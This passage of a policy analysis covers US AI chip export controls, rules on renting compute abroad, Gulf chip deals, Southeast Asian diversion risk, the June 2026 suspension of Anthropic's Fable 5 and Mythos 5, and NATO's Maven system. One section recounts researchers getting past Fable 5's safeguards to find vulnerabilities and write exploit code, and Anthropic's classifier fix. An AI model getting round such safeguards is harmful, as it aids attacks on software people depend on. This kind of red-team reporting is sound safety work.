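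In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions that industry and allied governments protested at the time. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it together with the control on model weights.

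For eighteen months there was no replacement rule, and chips leaked to Chinese companies. BIS's announcement left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still needed a licence. According to Mondaq, confirmation that it did came on 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips had been shipped by then. Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had by then become some of the largest importers of American AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. The administration had restored Poland's access, but it had also dropped the only limit on the countries where chips were leaking.

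### Bargaining with the Gulf

President Trump was touring the Gulf the week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, and the agreements he announced there show what replaced it. Besides the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a draft agreement reported that month would have let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would have gone to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The annual total was ten times what the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-group country over three years.

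In return, the Emirates promised to bring their safeguards against diversion closer to American ones. They also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. They had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and later raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion. These sums cover much more than AI, and some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway.

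The United States approved shipments slowly and in batches. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it would have been allotted under the draft agreement.

The number of chips that have arrived is harder to establish, because American law keeps individual export licences confidential and outsiders depend on what companies choose to announce. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates and had licences to ship 60,400 more. Measured in TPP, the total equals about 26,000 H100s, roughly half the Diffusion Rule's national allowance. The developers of the Abu Dhabi campus planned to open the first 200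 megawatts, 4% of the announced total, in 2026. Another government that wants similar terms should treat the Gulf's headline figures as upper limits and base its plans on the individual batches.

The Emirates have since gained a better legal position. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS changed its country groups in July 2026. Most advanced chips for the Emirates still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and companies on an approved list need no licence for these chips. The November 2026 rule kept these terms.

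A deal with a few named recipients should leak less than open sales, especially if American companies run most of the machines, but much then depends on each recipient. G42 had close ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms until it agreed, under American pressure, to remove their equipment. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is also within range of Iranian missiles. Licensing chips in batches gives Washington good leverage because it can withhold the next batch. That leverage weakens as American companies and officials come to rely on Gulf money, because a delay then hurts both sides.

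The deal mainly damages trust among countries outside it. Polish officials could read the Diffusion Rule, find their allowance and complain about the number. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what a country would have to offer to get the Emirates' terms, and most allies could not offer sovereign wealth.

### Controlling who rents the machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case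 by case.

Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the limit of 12 million, so 758 of them are enough to exceed it. National Law Review calculates that this is 95 ordinary servers of eight chips each, or five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single company import every year without a licence.

The threshold is also far below what it takes to train a frontier model. A Chinese laboratory that rented 758 H100s and got 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, about 989 trillion operations a second per chip, would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate it would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. A threshold this low can cover a cluster long before it is large enough to train a frontier model, but it also covers many tenants who would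 never try to train one.

Companies do most of the compliance work. A chip seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. Even a Japanese operator with no large Chinese tenants therefore has to give its American supplier enough information about its customers to prove that it has none. The rule also applies to chips already delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs authorisation when it turns existing machines over to large Chinese customers.

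Data centres that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS's ordinary review can itself take 90 days or longer, and Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to an operator whose application is still pending. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026) reports that in late November, after the 90 days had begun, Washington had not given clear guidance on how cloud providers should apply.

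The rule closes a large gap, but companies may still be able to get around it in at least two ways. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia from renting them in Virginia. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia, and an American provider earns the revenue. A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated providers. BIS adds up linked data centres that work as a single pool, which stops one operator from splitting a contract between its own sites, but separate providers would not obviously count as linked. Twenty scattered clusters would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but they would work well for running a trained one.

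An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, provided the machines running them do nothing else. According to Legal 500, some social media and e-commerce companies may benefit. ByteDance and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that rent computing power overseas, both run such systems on a huge scale. A data centre operator will find it difficult to confirm that a customer uses the chips only for recommendations and never to train a chatbot.

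### Is renting out a computer an export?

BIS used to hold that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules. It took this position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, in a series of such opinions, BIS reasoned that nothing had been exported because the customer uses the machine but never receives hardware or code.

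The November rule works around this without fully abandoning it. When chips are being shipped to a data centre, BIS regulates the shipment, which is clearly an export, and considers how the chips will be used on arrival. When the chips are already there, BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)". This part of the argument is weaker, because the term usually describes goods passing to a new user within one country, whereas here the servers stay in place and keep the same owner.

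In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the law gives BIS the authority for all of this. BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control access through cloud services, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. The firm also cannot identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

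Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that these words always covered a Chinese company that rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, even if somebody else bought and owned the chips. BIS advises companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable, and National Law Review treats them as retroactive. A Malaysian operator that was advised by lawyers in 2024 that renting was allowed may now have to decide whether to report itself.

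Lawyers' doubts may not help that operator in court, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the judicial review that American agencies ordinarily face, and a foreign company that sues BIS still needs its goodwill for the next shipment. The doubts matter more in diplomacy. If renting is an export, Washington has a claim to regulate whom a Japanese or German cloud company serves for as long as the company uses American chips. Otherwise, the company's customer list is a matter for its own government. Allied governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and they would do better to contest the definition of a transfer than the size of the threshold.

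### Thailand and the limits of alliance

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

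Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction. They do need the data-centre licence to serve large Chinese customers, since that control has no exception for American operators. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the exclusion could give American cloud firms an advantage over other operators in the country. A Thai bank can still rent computing power from Amazon in Bangkok, but a Thai telecoms company that wants to own its chips has to apply for a licence. The exclusion makes sense as a guard against diversion, because American prosecutors can pursue an American parent company. It also pushes these countries towards renting compute instead of owning it, and Washington can cut off rented compute more easily.

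Thailand is on the list despite its alliance with the United States. Thai soldiers fought beside Americans in Korea and Vietnam, and the two armed forces hold one of Asia's largest exercises together every year. In 2003 the United States named Thailand a major non-NATO ally, a status that brings military cooperation and easier access to American equipment. Brazil, a major non-NATO ally since 2019, is also on the list.

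The case against Thailand as a destination for AI chips is fairly good. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian data-centre capacity at between 32% and 63%, a wide range that mostly reflects how hard it is to trace ownership. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that about three-quarters of China's overseas AI computing would be in the region by the end of 2026. Renting computing power to a Chinese company is not smuggling, but the same business ties can be used to smuggle chips.

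*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its Bangkok subsidiary on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods.

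Diversion risk explains less once the comparison includes the Emirates. They have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and American officials worried for years that chips there would be diverted to China. The control on data centres with large Chinese customers applies everywhere, so the next table leaves it out.

| Country | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
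| Japan | No cap | No licence because of the destination |
| Poland | About 50,000 H100s over three years | No licence because of the destination |
| United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s over three years | Licence with a presumption of approval, none for listed companies |
| Thailand and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s over three years | Licence case by case, none for American-owned companies |

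The Diffusion Rule put Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand in the same group. Since then, Poland has been treated as a normal European ally, the Emirates have negotiated better terms, and Thailand faces stricter ones. One explanation is that vetting is easier in the Emirates, where a handful of large state-backed companies buy most of the chips, than in Thailand, which has more than 60 data centres and many foreign owners. Another is that the Emirates had more to offer. Both are probably true, and the Thai government can make vetting easier.

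Singapore has more reason than Thailand to feel badly treated. It helped found Pax Silica in December 2025, and less than a year later BIS put it on a list of diversion risks. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), a government spokesperson responds that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries were still studying the measure on 17 November, two days before it took effect, which suggests Singapore had little warning of the details.

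The three governments whose responses are known have not tried to defy the rule. They may resent it, but they have no other supplier of comparable chips. Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access for its companies. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told companies to follow American regulations if they want to stay in the market. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that Malaysia had already decided to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to act against anyone who re-exports chips and said her government would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming".

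Uncertainty has done more immediate harm than refusals. Nvidia reportedly stopped authorising server deliveries to all four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, so customers with no Chinese connection also had to wait. A manager at a Chinese data-centre builder in Thailand told Taiwan's Central News Agency that some potential clients had suspended their projects. A Japanese operator expected no direct effect on the Thai industry, and Thailand's central bank gave a qualified forecast of limited damage (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). They may be right about existing sites, but the risk is greater for the roughly 30 under construction, because lenders will hesitate to finance a building whose chips may never arrive.

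Some of the lost trust comes from American policy toward China. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. The conditions limit a product's shipments to China to half of what its maker ships to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). A Thai university that wants the same chip now also faces a case-by-case review. A market analyst cited in CNA's analysis thought the November rule gave President Trump new leverage in his talks with Xi Jinping that week. If he trades the rule away, Thailand will regain access to the chips for reasons unrelated to Thailand. China has condemned the rule, and The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry hinted at retaliation.

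The administration may not be settled on the policy either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split over whether to issue this one. The rule also has effects that look unplanned. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers headquartered in Israel, a founding member of Pax Silica, cannot qualify for the status that lets a foreign factory handle their advanced chips without a licence, unless they already have a separate approval.

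Even so, this rule is better suited to preventing leakage than the Diffusion Rule was, because it is based on who uses the chips and concentrates on the region where most known cases occurred. It also gives Washington continuing leverage over every data centre that wants newer chips, and it avoids insulting Poland and Portugal. The five listed countries bear most of the burden. BIS has at least published its criteria for judging their applications, including how well a country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement. Thailand can improve on both, but its record as an ally is not among the listed criteria.

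## Access to the strongest models and the risk of being cut off

A Thai data centre that cannot buy new chips can keep running the ones it has, but a ministry that uses a hosted model loses it when the supplier closes the account. Being cut off from a service it already uses can leave an ally worse off than if it had never had the service, because by then staff may have stopped doing the work by hand and the ministry may have let another contract lapse.

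Refusals and delays harm allies in different ways. An ally that is refused a technology has to do without it. The European Union was in this position with Anthropic's Mythos model and was still asking for access in June 2026. European defenders were no weaker than before, but attackers might have been getting stronger. A delay shortens an ally's head start over attackers. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, an ally that waits 30 days for a new American model loses about a seventh of the time it has to fix flaws before attackers get something similar. Neither amounts to being abandoned in war, and a patron could leave an ally to fight alone without cutting off its access to AI.

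### Power over a hub

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can use a commercial network to coerce others. International payments and internet traffic tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A government with the laws and agencies to give orders to a hub's owner can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

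One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

Washington has both powers over a hosted model, because it can legally use export controls to close the service, and the supplier's records could reveal what customers do with it. Anthropic kept customer data from Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A Polish agency that asks such a model to check its software for weaknesses may therefore leave a list of them with an American company for a month. American authorities have legal ways to demand company records, whether or not they would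 do so against an ally.

The theory fits AI models less well when a customer wants to leave. A bank stays with SWIFT because other banks use it, so even a technically better rival would struggle to attract customers. By contrast, a hospital chooses a model because it works well, and loses little if every other hospital uses a different one. American power over models therefore lasts only while American models stay ahead, and could end sooner if a rival model is good enough for the customer's work.

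Coercion also requires a demand. The United States wanted Iran to limit its nuclear programme, but in June 2026 it made demands only of Anthropic, not of the allies that lost access to the company's models. The order was also too broad to put pressure on any particular country, because it ended up cutting off Americans as well.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

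Allies had already waited for a place in Glasswing. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that the programme first admitted only American participants. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that by June, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including some in health care, communications, power and water.

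On Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before providing either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason, but he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

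The letter also covered "deemed exports". American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a Japanese engineer in New York also needed a licence. Anthropic's foreign staff needed one too, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

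Lutnick then travelled with President Trump to the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner on Monday, 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the plan would let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One diplomat said these could be countries or companies. Within three days of the order, G7 members, which do not include Poland or South Korea, thus had a chance to speak to the official who had signed it.

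Britain had helped to test the models but had no say in when they would return. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested both before their release. Asked whether Washington would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem, she said that Britain was in touch with the US government but that she could not speak for its export control decisions.

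The first relaxation came on Friday, 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a new letter from Lutnick, which said that safeguards now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source cited by The Indian Express, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A Japanese citizen working for an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while a bank in Tokyo still needed a licence. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

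On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Reports differ on what happened to Mythos 5, partly because Lutnick's announcement, which Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reproduces, mentions only Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that the government had lifted the controls on both models. It had restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations", it adds, and was still working with the government to extend access to other domestic and international Glasswing partners. A one-line update on 1 July adds that access to both models "is now restored", without naming the users. The most likely reading is that no licence requirement remained after 30 June, but that Anthropic continued to hold Mythos 5 back from foreign partners until the government agreed.

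| | Fable 5 in allied countries | Mythos in allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Open to all for three days | Selected organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 12 to 25 June | Nobody | No access to Mythos 5 |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Foreign staff of listed American organisations only |
| From 1 July | Open to all | Foreign Glasswing partners dependent on talks between Anthropic and the US government |

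The G7 plan had little apparent effect on these decisions. The letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but the partners were American. Neither that letter nor Anthropic's statement of 30 June mentions any scheme from the Evian talks for allied governments or companies. When Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, in September, it again offered the model only to American organisations and said that it was coordinating with the government on international access.

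Allies therefore faced two kinds of restriction. The order of 12 June was public within hours, had a legal basis that lawyers could examine, and ended on a known date. An ally could also ask Washington to withdraw it. The later limits on Mythos depended on an informal understanding between a company and its government, which made it harder for an ally to know whom to ask to lift them.

The order also left open the legal question of what the company exports when, as Reddie points out, only a hosted model's answers go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security faces the same difficulty when it treats renting out a computer as an export. Anthropic complied but objected in public, and the government withdrew the requirement less than three weeks later, so the episode did not settle whether Washington can use these powers again.

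### Britain loses its early look

Britain had better access than most allies before June. AISI was one of the few organisations that tested both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, and the British government used such tests to advise companies and regulators on their defences. Anthropic did not give the government Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official said that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models, that the companies were American, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The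 last claim is difficult to reconcile with the release of Fable 5, because Anthropic had both American and British government testers trying to defeat its safeguards in the weeks before launch. The official may have meant that the Americans always tested first.

There is good evidence that the request was made. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Neither company commented.

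The reversal is less well documented. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in a speech that Britain had been working with the American government to keep AISI's pre-release access to models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation.

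A named minister has confirmed that Britain expects to keep its access. The Telegraph remains the only source for the claim that his lobbying brought about the change, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg quotes an American official confirming that Washington had withdrawn its request. Narayan spoke of what AISI would be able to do, which does not establish that it had received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

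Britain had advantages that few allies could match. AISI finds weaknesses that the laboratories want to know about, so a company that shuts it out loses a skilled tester. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Estonia would need another way to get the executives' attention.

### Rules that few people have read

The September request may have followed from federal rules that the administration has kept private. These rules began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of models before release. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kerry writes that a 90-day review was originally under discussion. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the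 London defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export control law to require licences for two models. A laboratory that declines a voluntary review therefore knows that the government has other means of stopping its foreign sales. On the day Anthropic won back part of its access, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners.

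Officials completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that the large developers had read it by then, while most open-source developers had not. It also describes a coalition from the left and the right that wanted the framework made public. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

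The framework is more likely to delay allies' access to models than to ban it. Under the executive order, trusted partners receive a model after the US government does, and the official who defended the September request spoke of sharing models once American systems were secure. A flat ban would also be hard to reconcile with Narayan's assurance, unless it exempted Britain.

Early testing could still fail to serve its purpose if governments have to test one after another. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model on 1 March and gives American agencies the full 30 days. If British testers need two weeks and can't start until the Americans finish, the laboratory must either delay sales until mid-April or release the model before the British have results. A company in a close race would find it hard to give up two weeks of revenue. The British would do much better if both governments tested at the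 same time, as they apparently did with Fable 5.

As a result of the June dispute, Anthropic also promised American agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and technical staff to work with them during testing. It will send them its intelligence on misuse before publishing it. Allied governments received no comparable promises in the same announcement. They have reason to seek them, because an attack that Anthropic detects on its service may target a company in Warsaw.

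By December, the administration had turned to the laboratories' own conduct. On 3 December, its AI task force met companies that had signed an AI accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones concerns publishing the framework or supplying allies.

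### Can defence rest on access that others can revoke?

In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, said that the United States would restrict access to its models again and that Britain should train its own. Such proposals rest on the argument that revocable access is no basis for national defence. This argument assumes that revocation is reasonably likely, that it would do serious harm before the ally could find a replacement, and that a country should not base its defence on anything another state can take away.

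The risk of another cut-off depends on why the first one happened. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. If it was, better procedures could make a repeat unlikely. If the government was right to act, allies should expect more interruptions, because the same situation will recur with every powerful model.

The government had a serious worry. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5, which anyone could use, differs from it only in having safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials could not be sure how much further the method would go. Suspending a hosted model for two weeks is also mild compared with letting a dangerous capability spread, since customers can resume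 their work but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. One member of the Lords defended the Americans on roughly these grounds, adding that they had used the legislation available to them and that American companies had lost access too.

Anthropic's tests suggest otherwise. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, which the US government cannot withdraw. Every model it tested could also reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre tried the safeguards from before and after the order and considered both extraordinarily strong.

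Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with it. A method of getting past the safeguards works as well for a criminal in Texas as for one abroad, and the order also excluded legitimate users such as a hospital in Kyoto. Anthropic's eventual remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests regardless of the user's nationality. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming work, which makes the model slightly less useful for all customers.

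The problem will return. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to such methods is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company wants a common scale for rating how serious each method is, based on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. If governments adopted this scale, an ally could at least predict which discoveries would interrupt its service. Allies could not do this in June because the government had no public standard and gave no reason.

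The best reply to worries about harm is that the interruption was short. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5% of a year. It had been on the market for only three days before that, so few ministries can have come to depend on it. Ministries still had Opus 4.8 and could buy models from other suppliers.

The length of an interruption strongly affects the earlier comparison of relying and hedging, which used invented numbers. If a short interruption does only a tenth of the damage, an unprepared ally loses 40 units instead of 400, and a prepared one loses 15 instead of 150. Relying is then worth 80 − 40p and hedging 59.55 − 15p, where p is the probability of an interruption. The two are equal at p = 81.8%, compared with 9.8% before. An ally certain it would never lose access for more than a few weeks would rarely need to pay for a substitute.

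No ally could be certain of that on 12 June. The licence requirement had no end date, and ordinary licence reviews can take months. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer than users of Fable 5 did. A second American supplier would not necessarily have protected anyone, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Contracts with two companies under the same government protect well against a bankruptcy or a technical failure, but much less against an export order.

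Kerry thinks the distrust will outlast the interruption, and he compares the episode with the disclosures of American surveillance in 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Washington later introduced safeguards for foreigners, yet the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring data to the United States. An order against "foreign persons" makes a similar distinction between Americans and everyone else. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for tech sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". But many countries were already looking for alternatives. Kerry counts about 46 governments that have invested in some 135 national AI projects as of 2026, and some of those projects must have begun well before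 June.

Commercial pressure also gives allies some protection, because American suppliers need foreign customers and have reason to fight to keep them, but it works best for products with many customers. Anthropic, which had recently filed for a stock market listing, did fight, and its engineers met Commerce officials on the first working day after the order. Fable 5, which has a worldwide market, returned to all its users on 1 July. Mythos 5, which has few users and matters more to the defence of power grids and banks, went first to American organisations. The government also had better security reasons for caution over Mythos 5, so revenue may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a foreign defence ministry should not assume that a supplier's commercial interests will restore the service it needs most.

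Junior allies can reasonably base their defence on a supply that can be revoked, provided they get enough warning. Most alliances already involve this kind of dependence, as do Britain's nuclear missiles and the allies' F-35s, but these arrangements usually fail slowly. An air force with spare parts in its warehouse has months to negotiate or look elsewhere. Users of a hosted model do not have that time, and in June junior allies got no warning.

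The critics also need a better alternative. According to the University of Surrey's summary of Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, competing directly with the United States and China is "all but impossible" for Britain. An ally that turned down revocable access to the best models would usually have to use weaker ones, even if it might later do better with home-built models or a joint project like Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system.

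Much of the benefit of temporary access also lasts after the access ends. In two British government pilots, teams used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and a flaw that has been repaired stays repaired even if the supplier withdraws the model. A power company can reasonably use an American model to search old code, because it can tolerate a three-week gap in that work. It takes a much greater risk if the same model is its only means of detecting an intrusion. For that job it needs a fallback it controls, such as an older model on its own machines or staff who still know how to read the logs.

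## Shared military AI and the risk of being drawn into a war

In a joint military system, the patron might cut off an ally's access or use the ally's radars, officers or territory in a war the ally has not chosen. Allies still want to take part because shared battlefield data gives them warning of threats that their own sensors would miss.

### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose a Polish drone films a vehicle in a wood across the Russian border, and an American satellite photographs the same wood an hour later. Software matches the two reports as probably showing the same missile launcher, a step known as fusion. A model then ranks the launcher against other possible targets and suggests which unit could hit it. A commander, advised by intelligence officers and lawyers, approves or rejects the strike. If the commander approves, a unit fires and the sensors check the result.

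| Step | What a junior ally may contribute | What it can see | Where it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar tracks, images, intercepted signals | Everything its own sensors collect | It can withhold data or attach conditions |
| Fusion | Analysts who check the matches | The combined picture, if its staff have accounts | It can bar some uses of its data, if the software enforces this |
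| Proposing targets | Staff officers | Proposals in joint headquarters, but not in the patron's own | Its officers can object or step aside |
| Decision | A commander or national representative | Operations in which it takes part | It can veto targets, if the allies have agreed to this |
| Action | Aircraft, missiles, bases, airspace | Missions by its forces or from its territory | It can hold back its forces, and close its bases if the basing agreement allows |

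An ally has the most control over the first and last steps, because it owns the sensors and the forces. Its control over the steps in between depends on the software's rules and on whether its officers are present.

### NATO's Maven system

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, supports the three middle steps. NATO's technology agency, NCIA, bought a version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. The agency's announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), lists intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses. The purchase took six months, which is very fast for NATO. A representative of the alliance's military headquarters told Janes (2025) that nine member countries were already using Maven.

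NATO did not disclose the price of Palantir's Maven AI, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) repeats a Euronews figure of €480 million, which neither NATO nor Palantir appears to have confirmed.

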